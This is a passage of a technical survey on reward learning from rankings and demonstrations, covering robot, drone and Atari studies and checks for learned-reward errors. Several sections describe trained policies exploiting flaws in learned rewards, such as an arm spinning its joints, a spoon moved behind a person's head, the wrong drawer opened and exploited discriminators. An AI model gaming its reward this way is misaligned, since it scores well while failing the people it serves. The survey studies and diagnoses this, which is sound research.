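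Limits have an advantage when demonstrators are equally good at different things. RankIRL would rank drivers 1 and 2 equally and learn nothing from the difference between them, while their limits reduced the gap from 1 to ⅔. Ranking single trajectories avoids much of this problem, because a judge who watches driver 1 take the sunny track on one run and the muddy track on the next can say which run was better, even though the two drivers are tied overall.

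## Rewards that fit the rankings but mislead the learner

A reward can order almost every pair of trajectories correctly and still train a bad policy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) produced this failure deliberately and studied what makes it worse. The learner had much better data than T-REX had, with tens of thousands of correct comparisons. Some of the trajectories came from an expert, so the learner did not have to extrapolate beyond the best behaviour in the data.

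### Accurate on pairs, misleading as a goal

The main experiments used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, the robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward and ran it with six levels of random action. D-REX adds random actions in the same way, but to a cloned policy, and it doesn't label pairs by true return as Tien and colleagues did. The largest data set had 324 trajectories, which form 52,326 pairs.

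They fitted a neural network to these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss, then trained a policy on the network's output for a million steps. The test set contained 1,770 pairs from 60 new trajectories, produced in the same way. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the policy trained on the learned reward, and the second is for a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test pairs correct | Learned return | True return | Success |
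|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The first policy had a low true return but a higher learned return than the good policy. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimized the learned reward successfully, and the reward itself was wrong. If reinforcement learning had failed, the first policy's learned return would have been low too.

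On a fourth robot, HalfCheetah, the reward learned from the largest data set ordered 99.7% of validation pairs correctly, but the policy was again poor. Unlike in the earlier cases, the learned reward gave the good policy a higher return than the poor one (816 against 191), so the main problem was the reinforcement learning. HalfCheetah is an easy test because its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input. T-REX and D-REX both did well on it.

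### How the policy finds the error

In Reacher, the failure developed in four steps:

1. In the training data, states with a high reward had slightly faster joints on average.
2. The network therefore gave joint speed a small positive weight. This did little harm to its ordering of the training pairs.
3. Reinforcement learning increased the learned return by making the arm spin very fast, which earned more than reaching the target.
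4. The training data contained no such spinning, so no comparison had ever penalised it.

The reward correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it ranked a folded arm that was also spinning above both.

In Feeding, the network was misled by a relevant feature, the signed difference between spoon and mouth. Most training runs approached the mouth from the front, where this difference shrinks along with the distance. Behind the head, it keeps falling while the distance grows. Because the network relied on the signed difference rather than the distance, the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and even behind the person's head.

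The rover can make the same mistake with two features. Suppose the true reward is 2 for each sunny cell and 0 for wheel speed, but better drivers also drive faster. The learned reward gives both features a weight of 1.

| Run | Sunny cells | Total wheel speed | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Driver 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Driver 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
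| Driver 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Spinning in the shade | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The learned reward orders all six pairs of drivers correctly. It also matches the true reward's gaps between them, so the two rewards have the same Bradley–Terry loss. If training starts with both weights at zero, they stay equal because sun and speed always rise together. Adding more drivers of this kind would leave the weights equal, and the learned reward would rank held-out pairs of them with 100% accuracy. But a policy trained on this reward spins its wheels in the shade and gets no true reward.

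One comparison would prevent this: a judge ranking the spinning run below driver 2's. The weight on sun must then be more than ten times the weight on speed, so driver 4's run scores higher than the spinning run. More comparisons among ordinary drivers can't provide this information, because none of them spins.

Preference learning for language models has the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a distribution shift, in which optimisation makes rare outputs common and the reward model's accuracy on the original data no longer guarantees good results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found that accuracy alone can fail to predict how far optimisation will go wrong.

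### What makes the problem worse

Tien and colleagues varied the inputs, labels, data and network. In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used. Removing the other inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as more of them were left in. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in Feeding, where the main error involved a relevant input.

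Leaving out relevant inputs also did serious damage. When the reward network could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. Success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the robot could do the task without seeing the food, but the network could not learn the reward without it. (The 97% is also far above the 60% for Feeding in the main test, so results on this task depend heavily on the set-up.)

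Sometimes the network had the necessary inputs but could not combine them. For example, a good scratch requires contact, limited force and movement from the previous contact point. Larger networks, more data and perfect labels all failed to produce a policy that scratched properly. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated a successful scratch.

Small changes to the labels had large effects. One simulated judge followed the Bradley–Terry model and got about 3% of the pairs wrong. Another made no mistakes but skipped pairs in which both runs were poor. Both judges led to much worse policies than a perfect judge did, although test accuracy was just as high or higher. The result for the judge that skipped pairs supports ranking bad attempts against each other. T-REX tolerated about 15% of wrongly ordered pairs on Hopper, so sensitivity to labeling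 errors depends on the task.

More data helped unevenly. Each cell gives test accuracy, followed by the policy's success rate.

| Task | 780 pairs | 7,140 pairs | 52,326 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 93.9%, 4% | 96.2%, 5% | 96.6%, 10% |
| Feeding | 89.1%, 6% | 96.0%, 44% | 97.6%, 60% |
| Itch Scratching | 86.9%, 0% | 91.8%, 0.3% | 92.8%, 1% |

The failure persists at every data set size, as Tien and colleagues emphasise, but Feeding's success rate rose tenfold as the data set grew. In Reacher, the success rate also rose, but the true return fell from −13.3 with the smallest data set to −42.7 with the largest.

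Larger networks did not reliably help either. To see why, Tien and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true rewards using EPIC, which ignores differences in scale and shaping. A larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the states in the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states visited during policy training (0.707 against 0.598).

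They also tried two remedies. The first penalised the policy for leaving the training data, using a discriminator to detect when it did. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy exploited the discriminator's errors too. The second added comparisons of the latest policy's trajectories over 50 rounds, but the policy remained poor. One comparison was enough in the rover example, but a reward learned for a robot with dozens of inputs may have many errors to find.

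### Sorting a fixed set of recordings

Offline learning makes the problem harder because the learner has to work with existing recordings. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces Confusing Minigrid, a set of six small grid tasks for studying this problem. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. Good runs end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water predicts success, but an agent rewarded for calm water can earn that reward by stopping anywhere.

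In the other three tasks, the goal usually has a particular position or colour during training but not in the test. Chen and colleagues also limited low-return runs to 10% of the data, reasoning that people avoid serious failures in practice. This limit removes many of the runs that could expose a false goal.

The proposed remedy, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), uses some of its questions to have a judge compare random pairs of recordings. It then repeatedly selects the recording whose rank would be most informative about the reward, and the judge places it in a sorted list. Each placement also implies comparisons with every other recording in the list. A full list of 30 recordings without ties implies 435 comparisons, but about 110 well-chosen questions are enough to sort it.

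With the same number of questions, IMPEC had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning on all six tasks. In the lava barrier task, for example, it scored 17.7 against 8.7. IMPEC did better mainly because it had fewer complete failures, in which the agent pursued the false goal. In a separate test with 25 seeds, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method six times. The ordinary method needed about ten times as much data to become as consistent.

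The evidence is modest. The p-value is 0.082 for the difference in failures and below 0.05 for only one of the six differences in return. The judge also made almost no errors, which matters because one wrong answer during sorting can imply many wrong comparisons. Still, the result suggests that choosing and connecting comparisons well can partly make up for a biased set of recordings.

### Reasons for a preference

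A judge could also explain their choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube was always the same colour during training, but the test swapped the colours.

With measurements as input, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward for picking up the cube ordered 98% of pairs correctly before the swap and 54% after it. With images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, far below chance, so the network had mostly learned the colour. But the reward for pushing the cube, with measurements as input, still ordered 99% of pairs correctly after the swap.

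The ReCouPLe method attaches a reason such as "the cube is larger" to each comparison. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space the network uses to represent trajectories. Training then requires the part of the representation along that direction to explain the preference. In a stricter version, the rest of the representation must contribute equally to both trajectories' returns.

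With two tasks, this version raised accuracy after the swap to 82% with measurements as input and 71% with images. With four tasks and images, it reached 96%. Part of that gain came from the variety of tasks, because the larger cube was red in two and blue in the others. An ordinary reward trained on all four tasks without any reasons reached 53%.

Ordinary comparisons helped little on their own. As the number per task rose from 200 to 2,000, the methods without ReCouPLe's training rule soon stopped improving, while ReCouPLe reached 91%. It still reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. But Hwang and colleagues generated all the reasons automatically, and real judges may give vague or mistaken ones.

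### Success and failure can rise together

Tien and colleagues could recognise their failures by the low success rates. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which success rose along with one kind of failure. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a general reward model for robot videos built from comparisons of trajectories. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but openings of the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%.

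Training on the simulator's own measure of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong openings by only 1.6. The problem also occurred on a physical robot, where wrong openings rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after training on Robometer.

The error was hard to see in Robometer's overall accuracy. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure with a probability of 0.850. About 17% of the failures were wrong-drawer openings, and for those the probability was 0.539, little better than guessing. For all other failures it was about 0.91.

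Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy π₀:

$$\pi(\tau)\propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\kappa}$$

Here r is the learned reward for a whole run and κ is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all runs. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer openings 0.61 and all runs 0.32, so both were bound to become more common and replace runs that achieved little.

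The initial policy already opened the wrong drawer in one run out of seven so, unlike in 2022, the policy did not have to discover strange behaviour. Keeping a policy close to its starting point therefore slows this failure but doesn't prevent it.

Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by moving every object not named in the instruction back to its original position, rendering the images again and scoring the new images. Success then rose by 14.1 points, and wrong openings rose by 1.9. The repair requires a simulator during training.

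### Demonstrations have the same weakness, and another

Misleading features can also affect rewards learned without rankings. Michaud, Gleave and Russell, in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), give the example of a car whose dashboard light shows when it is braking. The learner may come to reward braking whenever the light is on, although the light is not a reason to brake. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) reports that pooling demonstrations from different experts can also introduce false correlations into an IRL reward.

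In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) measured how much irrelevant details hinder maximum entropy IRL. Their robot arm learned from demonstrations how a person wanted it to deliver a mug, for instance by keeping away from a laptop. The state had 19 numbers, and each preference concerned only some of them. They used a language model to identify the relevant numbers from an instruction, then penalised the learned reward if it changed when the other numbers did. Without these two steps, IRL with the same kind of instructions needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

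However, IRL that can simulate the environment has a safeguard that T-REX and D-REX lack. Suppose maximum entropy IRL starts with the rover's wrong weights, (1, 1), and driver 4 is the demonstrator. If the five runs in the table are the only possible ones, the model gives spinning a probability of 99%, so it predicts almost no sunny cells and a wheel speed of 11.9. The demonstration has 3 sunny cells and a wheel speed of 4. Because of these differences, the next step raises the weight on sun and cuts the weight on speed by more than twice as much. GAIL and AIRL have a similar safeguard, because their discriminators train on the policy's latest runs.

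T-REX and D-REX freeze their learned rewards, so later data cannot correct the error. This problem is specific to fixed sets of rankings. Collecting comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, can catch the error, though the 50 rounds that Tien and colleagues tried were not enough.

Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found in *EvIL* that rewards learned by adversarial IRL often fail to train a good new policy from scratch, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. Because GAIL's policy improves in small steps, the final reward only has to guide a policy that is already good, and may be useless for training a new one. Older IRL methods avoid this by solving the whole task again each time they update the reward. Sapora and colleagues improved retraining by combining several reward networks, sometimes resetting the policy, and using a more stable loss.

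Rankings may be safer when demonstrations contain only good behaviour. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists T-REX's ranked, suboptimal trajectories among the ways to make a reward more reliable in unfamiliar states. Tien and colleagues did not run IRL on their tasks, so their results do not show whether IRL or learning from rankings fails more often.

### Checks that expose the failure

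The most direct check is to score trajectories from the trained policy and from a policy known to be good, using both the learned and the true reward. Two policies are needed because the scale and offset of a learned return are arbitrary. If the trained policy scores higher on the learned reward but lower on the true reward, the learned reward is wrong. If the good policy scores higher on both, as in HalfCheetah, the problem is more likely to be in the policy's training.

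When no true reward is available, a judge can compare the trained policy's runs with the best recordings. Ten pairs may be enough. If the learned reward ranks the policy's run higher in all ten and the judge disagrees on nine, chance is a poor explanation, because a judge choosing at random would disagree on nine or more only about 1% of the time. The judge should also record how the runs fail, because a success rate alone would not have revealed the wrong drawers.

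Some problems can be detected before the policy is trained. Luo and colleagues run the initial policy, label the outcomes and calculate the average learned reward for each type of outcome. They flag the reward if a harmful outcome scores higher than the runs it could replace. The check took 120 to 512 runs, while training a policy once took 5,040. Its predictions held in all nine of their studies, and seven of them were made before training. The check covers only failures that the initial policy already produces and that someone has thought to label, so it would probably have missed Reacher's spinning.

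Changing the inputs can reveal what the reward depends on. One test is to swap the cubes' colours. Hwang and colleagues' *Masked IRL* added random noise to irrelevant inputs and measured how much the reward varied. Both tests require knowing which inputs should not matter. Tien and colleagues instead calculated how sensitive the reward was to each input and compared this with how much that input varied during the policy's runs. In Reacher, the reward was only slightly sensitive to joint speed, but speeds varied so widely that joint speed was still decisive.

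Researchers can also measure how far the policy has moved from the training data without knowing the true reward. Tien and colleagues trained a discriminator to distinguish the policy's states from those in the training data and used it to estimate the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. In Feeding, the divergence rose from 4.7 to 45.7 when the reward network could not observe the food. But in Reacher's largest data set, label errors reduced it from 7.4 to 6.7. A large divergence is a reason to have a judge watch the policy's runs, though they are worth watching even when it is small.

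## Rankings in robot manipulation and drone flight

Learned rewards are harder to check outside simulation because tasks such as folding shorts have no known true reward to compare them with, and every practice run on a physical robot takes time and supervision. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 trained physical robots with rewards learned at least partly from comparisons.

### Preferences along several dimensions

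Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, had annotators compare two videos of a robot on several named qualities, such as speed and hygiene, instead of choosing the better run overall. Three of the authors worked on collecting the preferences, and the paper doesn't say how many people gave labels. The method has four steps:

1. For each pair of complete runs, the annotator picks the better one on each dimension. The researchers discard ties.
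2. A single reward model learns all the dimensions. It is a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, and its input includes the name of the dimension to score. It outputs a number at each sampled moment, and the sum is the run's score on that dimension. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. The policy learns to reproduce every recorded run, good or bad, with the run's scores written into its instruction.
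4. To get good behaviour, the user writes high scores into the instruction. The robot then records new runs, and the cycle can repeat.

Unlike T-REX, this method never searches for behaviour that maximises the learned reward. It is therefore probably less prone to exploiting errors in the reward, as happened with the spinning arm in Reacher, but asking for scores far above any in the data may still produce strange behaviour.

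The tests used a robot arm and two cameras. In one task, the arm set a table with two plates, cutlery and a cup. In the others, it moved toast from a tray to a plate, folded shorts three times, and put a cube into a chosen bowl out of three. For the toast task, annotators named their own dimensions and produced 41 different labels. According to the appendix, the dimensions for the other tasks were fixed in advance.

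The table shows success rates. Filtered cloning adds the robot's own successful runs to the demonstrations before cloning them. The two columns before the last use a single overall preference. The first of these uses as many pairs as the full method, and the second uses three to six times as many.

| Task | Cloning | Filtered cloning | Overall, same pairs | Overall, more pairs | Several dimensions |
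|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Toast | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Shorts | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Cube | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The toast result is the most convincing. The robot succeeded in 10% of runs with 1,492 overall preferences and in 70% with 295 pairs, each labelled on about five dimensions. Both methods used about the same number of labels, so label count can't explain the difference. The smaller gap on the shorts could be due to chance, since each method had only about 20 runs.

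The cube task favours the new method because neither a cloned policy nor one that receives a single overall score has any input that specifies the bowl. Those policies should choose correctly about a third of the time. Without this task, the averages are 0.73 for the method with several dimensions, 0.40 for filtered cloning and 0.39 for the better of the overall-preference versions.

The advantage was also much smaller in a simulated task that involved putting two objects into the correct boxes in order. Preferences on several dimensions gave a success rate of 0.84, a single overall preference gave up to 0.79, and neither kind of cloning exceeded 0.09. A single overall preference therefore provided most of the improvement over cloning. The abstract reports a gain of 38 percentage points across all six tasks, but that figure is the average for the four real-world tasks.

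### What a single order leaves out

Suppose a robot uses the spatula in one run but drops the toast, and in another plates the toast neatly but picks it up with the gripper's fingers. An annotator who has to choose the better run overall must weigh hygiene against plating. If annotators' answers split evenly, the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two runs equal returns. Asking about hygiene and plating separately would clearly show that the first run is cleaner and the second is better plated.

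Training on overall preferences could eventually produce the same result, because a run that is both clean and neat ranks above the other two. But such runs are rare while the robot is still learning, so comparisons are often between runs with different faults.

Keeping the dimensions separate also lets the policy combine behaviours that never occurred together. In a simulated task, the demonstrations included fast and slow placements of a nut on the left peg, but only slow placements on the right. When asked for the right peg and high speed, the policy trained on separate dimensions needed 253 steps on average, compared with at least 392 for policies trained on overall preferences.

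However, separate orders don't show how to weigh one criterion against another. The rover's trajectory A, for example, comes first for sun but last for avoiding mud. Neither order shows whether the extra sun is worth the extra mud, but an overall preference for A over B does. In Freeform Preference Learning, whoever writes the target scores makes that trade-off, and Torne and colleagues list the choice of those scores as a limitation.

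Annotators also produced separate labels about 1.85 times as fast as overall preferences, because one viewing yields several labels. At five labels per pair, however, each pair takes about 2.7 times as long to label.

### A thousand comparisons for a drone

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) taught a 220-gram drone to fly continuous vertical loops. The policy trained in a simulator while one annotator compared pairs of 1.25-second clips. The annotator saw 1,064 pairs and gave 1,000 usable answers. The whole process, including training, took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

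Their method, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), trains five reward networks and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\Phi\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where m is a clip's average predicted return, s is the uncertainty in that return, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose two clips have predicted returns that differ by 1. The Bradley–Terry model always gives the better clip a 73% chance of winning. REC gives it 92% if both uncertainties are 0.5, but only 64% if both are 2.

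To calculate s, REC assumes that the errors at different time steps are independent. This is doubtful, because a network that overrates one moment of a loop probably overrates the next. A clip has about 60 steps at the drone's 50 commands per second, so if the errors were perfectly correlated, the true uncertainty would be about eight times as large.

REC also gives the policy a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree and restarts the worst network before each round of reward training. To measure the effect of these changes, Merk and colleagues replaced the annotator with a simulated judge that followed a hand-written reward. They scored the policies by the same reward, using three random seeds per method.

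| Training method | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 432.4 | 190.8 |
| Standard preference learning | 238.9 | 157.5 |
| With REC's formula | 281.0 | 187.4 |
| With REC's formula and bonus | 153.9 | 174.2 |
| Full REC | 382.4 | 80.8 |

REC reached 88.4% of the score from training directly on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for standard preference learning. But the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so three seeds are too few to establish that REC is better. The researchers attribute the largest gains to the formula and the bonus. This fits their results on a simulated walking task, but on the drone the average fell when they added the bonus and rose only when they also restarted networks.

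The real flights are stronger evidence that a policy can learn a useful skill from preferences. A policy trained on the annotator's answers flew the loops on the physical drone without further training. Another learned a vertical figure-eight from human preferences alone, without a hand-written reward or a change of settings. But these flights don't show which method is best, because the policy from standard preference learning also flew the loops.

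### A hand-written reward as the standard of accuracy

The hand-written reward favours speed around a target circle and penalises leaving the plane of the loop and giving abrupt commands. The annotator had designed this reward, but their preferences matched its ranking on only 561 of 924 pairs (60.7%), excluding 76 ties.

This is a serious problem for measuring accuracy with such a reward. A learned reward that matched all the annotator's choices would score only 60.7% against the hand-written one and look little better than chance. The 88.4% figure avoids this problem only because the simulated judge also used the hand-written reward. It measures how well REC recovers a known reward, not how good the loops look to a person. Atari is different because the game's score defines success.

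Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the limits of hand-written rewards, since observers judge qualities such as smoothness and timing that are hard to put into a formula. There are other possible causes:

- **Inconsistent answers.** The annotator may have made mistakes on close pairs. If mistakes explained all the disagreement, the annotator would repeat their own answers on only about 52 to 61% of pairs. Showing some pairs twice would have tested this, but the study reports no such check.
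- **Hidden information.** The annotator could see the drone's path but not its energy use or exact rotation rates, and the view depended on the camera angle. The reward may sometimes have been right about things the annotator couldn't see.
- **Difficult pairs.** The system deliberately selected some pairs because its reward networks disagreed about them. Agreement on randomly chosen pairs might have been higher.

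Neither the reward nor a single annotator is a reliable standard for comparing these policies. Independent judges could compare flights without knowing how each policy was trained. Merk and colleagues leave studies with several annotators to future work.

### Recognising success without a better reward

In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) developed a reward model that uses observations of a robot to estimate how much of its task is complete, from 0 to 1. It learns from elapsed time in successful runs and from comparisons between moments of the same run. If the robot drops a cup, for example, estimated progress must be lower after the drop than before it. During policy training, changes in estimated progress supplement a reward of 1 for success.

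To test whether comparing whole trajectories would work as well, the researchers trained a separate version on pairs of successful and failed runs. This version, rather than Event2Reward itself, identified the successful run in 95.0% of held-out pairs, averaged over ten simulated household tasks.

Accuracy also depended on the order of the two runs. Over all 433 pairs, each tested in both orders, accuracy was 92.6% when the successful run came first and 99.3% when it came second. T-REX can't have this problem because it scores each trajectory separately, whereas this model takes both as input together.

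The researchers then trained policies on four of the simulated tasks, with five seeds each. The table shows the average success rate over training and the success rate at the last evaluation.

| Reward model's training data | Average during training | Last evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| None (success reward only) | 14.9% | 27.1% |
| Elapsed time | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Elapsed time and whole-run comparisons | 19.4% | 46.9% |
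| Comparisons between moments | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| Elapsed time and comparisons between moments | 36.7% | 74.7% |

Adding whole-run comparisons made almost no difference, another case where high pairwise accuracy was a poor guide to the policy's return. But this result is weak evidence about T-REX, because the network had separate outputs for comparing runs and estimating progress, and only the progress estimate supplied the reward. T-REX trains the rewards themselves so that their totals put the runs in the correct order.

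The scale of a reward can matter, as shown by the version whose final stage of training used only comparisons between moments. This version was the most likely to predict a drop when a robot permanently lost progress, doing so in 59% of comparisons, against 54% for the version that also used elapsed time. But its estimates varied by only 0.002 within an average run, too little to have much influence beside a reward of 1 for success. Adding elapsed time increased that variation to 0.51.

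Nie and colleagues also tested Event2Reward on physical robot arms. After 30 minutes of training, arms using Event2Reward averaged 60.0% success on three insertion tasks, such as plugging in a network cable. The average was 37.8% with Robometer, the general reward model that had encouraged a robot to open the wrong drawer, and 23.3% with the success reward alone. On three other tasks, including stacking bowls, the averages were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%, in the same order.

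Robometer learns partly from comparisons of whole trajectories, so its lead of about 15 points over the success reward is some evidence that these comparisons help on real robots. But Robometer also learns from elapsed time and success labels, and this experiment doesn't separate the effects of the three.

### The missing comparison with IRL

The baselines in these studies are mostly cloning, hand-written or success-only rewards, and other learned reward models. None is demonstration-based IRL, so the results show that comparisons can help train physical robots, but they don't show that comparisons produce more accurate or stable rewards than IRL does.

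The nearest real-robot comparison is the table-tennis experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which SSRR succeeded far more often than AIRL. The researchers guided the arm by hand through five deliberately weak strokes that sent the ball slowly and only just over the net. Of the two methods, only SSRR produced results that differed significantly from these demonstrations on at least one measure of the stroke. But nobody ranked the strokes, and SSRR relies on AIRL's reward, so the experiment compares AIRL with an extension of it.

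Two other studies come close to this comparison. *Rank2Reward* (2024) includes six tasks on a physical arm and lists GAIL and AIRL among its baselines, but it learns the order of moments within expert videos, not a ranking of better and worse attempts. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) also reports experiments on a robot. Its method uses a few rankings to set how much weight AIRL gives each demonstration, so it combines rankings with AIRL instead of comparing the two approaches.

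No published experiment appears to compare a reward learned from human rankings with one learned by IRL on the same physical robot. The drone would be a practical platform for this comparison. A skilled pilot could demonstrate loops for AIRL, and an annotator could rank weaker attempts for a preference method. Both policies could train in the same simulator before independent judges compared their real flights. Recording how long the pilot and the annotator worked would also show which kind of data took more human effort.

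## Learning from rankings and demonstrations together

A learner can use both rankings and demonstrations. Someone who can drive the rover a little can record one run and then compare the rover's own attempts as it learns. The recording shows roughly what to aim for, and the comparisons can correct what the driver did badly. Some experiments that combine the two also test each kind of feedback alone under the same conditions, which makes them useful for comparing rankings with demonstrations.

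### Expert play and comparisons in Atari

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined them in nine games. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each game. Training then had four steps:

1. Train a policy to imitate the recordings.
2. Run that policy, cut its play into clips of 1.7 seconds, and have a judge compare 500 pairs.
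3. Fit a reward network to the answers with the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. Train the policy on the learned reward for 50 million steps, adding comparisons of its latest play and updating the reward network along the way.

The largest runs used 6,800 comparisons, and others used a half, a quarter or a sixth of that. In most runs, a program that knew the game's score made the comparisons. At 750 pairs an hour, a person would need about nine hours to label all 6,800, while the recorded demonstrations lasted between 12 and 84 minutes per game. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, though this estimate ignores the time the tester spent learning the games.

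In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues also added 1,000 labels without asking the judge. They paired each of the policy's first clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and labelled the expert's clip as better. The "Both" column below includes these labels. The last column shows an agent that had the same demonstrations and trained on the true score.

| Game | Demonstrator's average | Comparisons only | Both | Demonstrations and true score |
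|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not tabulated | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |

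Ibarz and colleagues conclude that combining demonstrations with comparisons outperforms either alone. This holds overall, but comparisons alone did at least as well as the combination in four of the six games with figures for both. Demonstrations helped most in Q\*bert and in the three games at the bottom of the table. In those three, a player has to explore a long way before scoring, and a judge can't reward progress that the agent never makes. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly in these games.

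The combined method also beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games with only about 1,000 comparisons. The imitation baseline learned no reward, so this isn't a comparison with IRL. Stability across seeds is hard to judge from three runs per setting. Scores in Breakout varied a lot because they depended on whether the agent discovered that it could tunnel behind the wall.

One objection to T-REX's scores is that a policy could do well merely by collecting a positive reward at every step. This objection applies less to these scores because Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of games from the agent and centred the learned reward on zero.

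### A head start for the demonstrator's actions

The agent learned a Q-value for each action, which estimates the discounted return that follows it. At every state in the recordings, an extra loss penalised the agent unless the demonstrator's action had a Q-value at least 1 higher than every alternative. This margin is large compared with the learned reward, which had a standard deviation of only 0.05 per step.

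Suppose the agent estimates from experience that the demonstrator's action is worth 2 and another action is worth 2.5. The agent should take the other action, but the extra loss keeps pushing its estimate for the demonstrator's action towards 3.5. If the demonstrator is weak, the loss makes it harder for the agent to improve. This probably happened in Enduro, where the agent scored 1,600 without demonstrations and 1,200 with them.

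The same loss could also keep an agent's performance below that of a good demonstrator. An expert may drive the rover along a narrow ridge because they can keep it there, while a less skilled agent would do better to go around. The loss favours the ridge even if the agent keeps driving the rover off it.

Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing the loss out during training. The score rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so the agent still needed the expert's guidance in those two games. The loss is probably not the only reason the combined method stayed below the demonstrator in six games. The learned reward isn't the only reason either, because agents trained on the true score also fell short in five of the six.

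### Human judges and frozen rewards

Ibarz and colleagues repeated some runs with human contractors as judges, who mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. Simulated errors at those rates did little harm in most games but serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also penalised deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Results with human judges were clearly worse in these three games, better in Beam Rider, and similar in most of the others.

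Ibarz and colleagues also tested a reward that is fixed before the policy trains, as it is in T-REX. They took the reward network from a successful run, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The frozen reward never did significantly better than one that kept learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because the new agent found behaviour with a high predicted return but a low game score. When the reward kept learning from new comparisons, judges could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common, and Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting failures of this kind. This remedy doesn't always work, since Tien and colleagues' robots still performed poorly after 50 rounds of new comparisons.

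### One demonstration, then questions

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used demonstrations to narrow down the reward itself. Their method, DemPref, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and keeps a probability distribution over the weights. Demonstrations set the starting distribution:

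$$P(w \mid \tau_1,\dots,\tau_n)\;\propto\; e^{\beta\, w\cdot\sum_i\Phi(\tau_i)}$$

Here Φ(τ) lists a trajectory's feature totals, and β is the demonstrator's rationality. DemPref then generates pairs of trajectories whose comparison should rule out as many weights as possible and updates the distribution after each answer.

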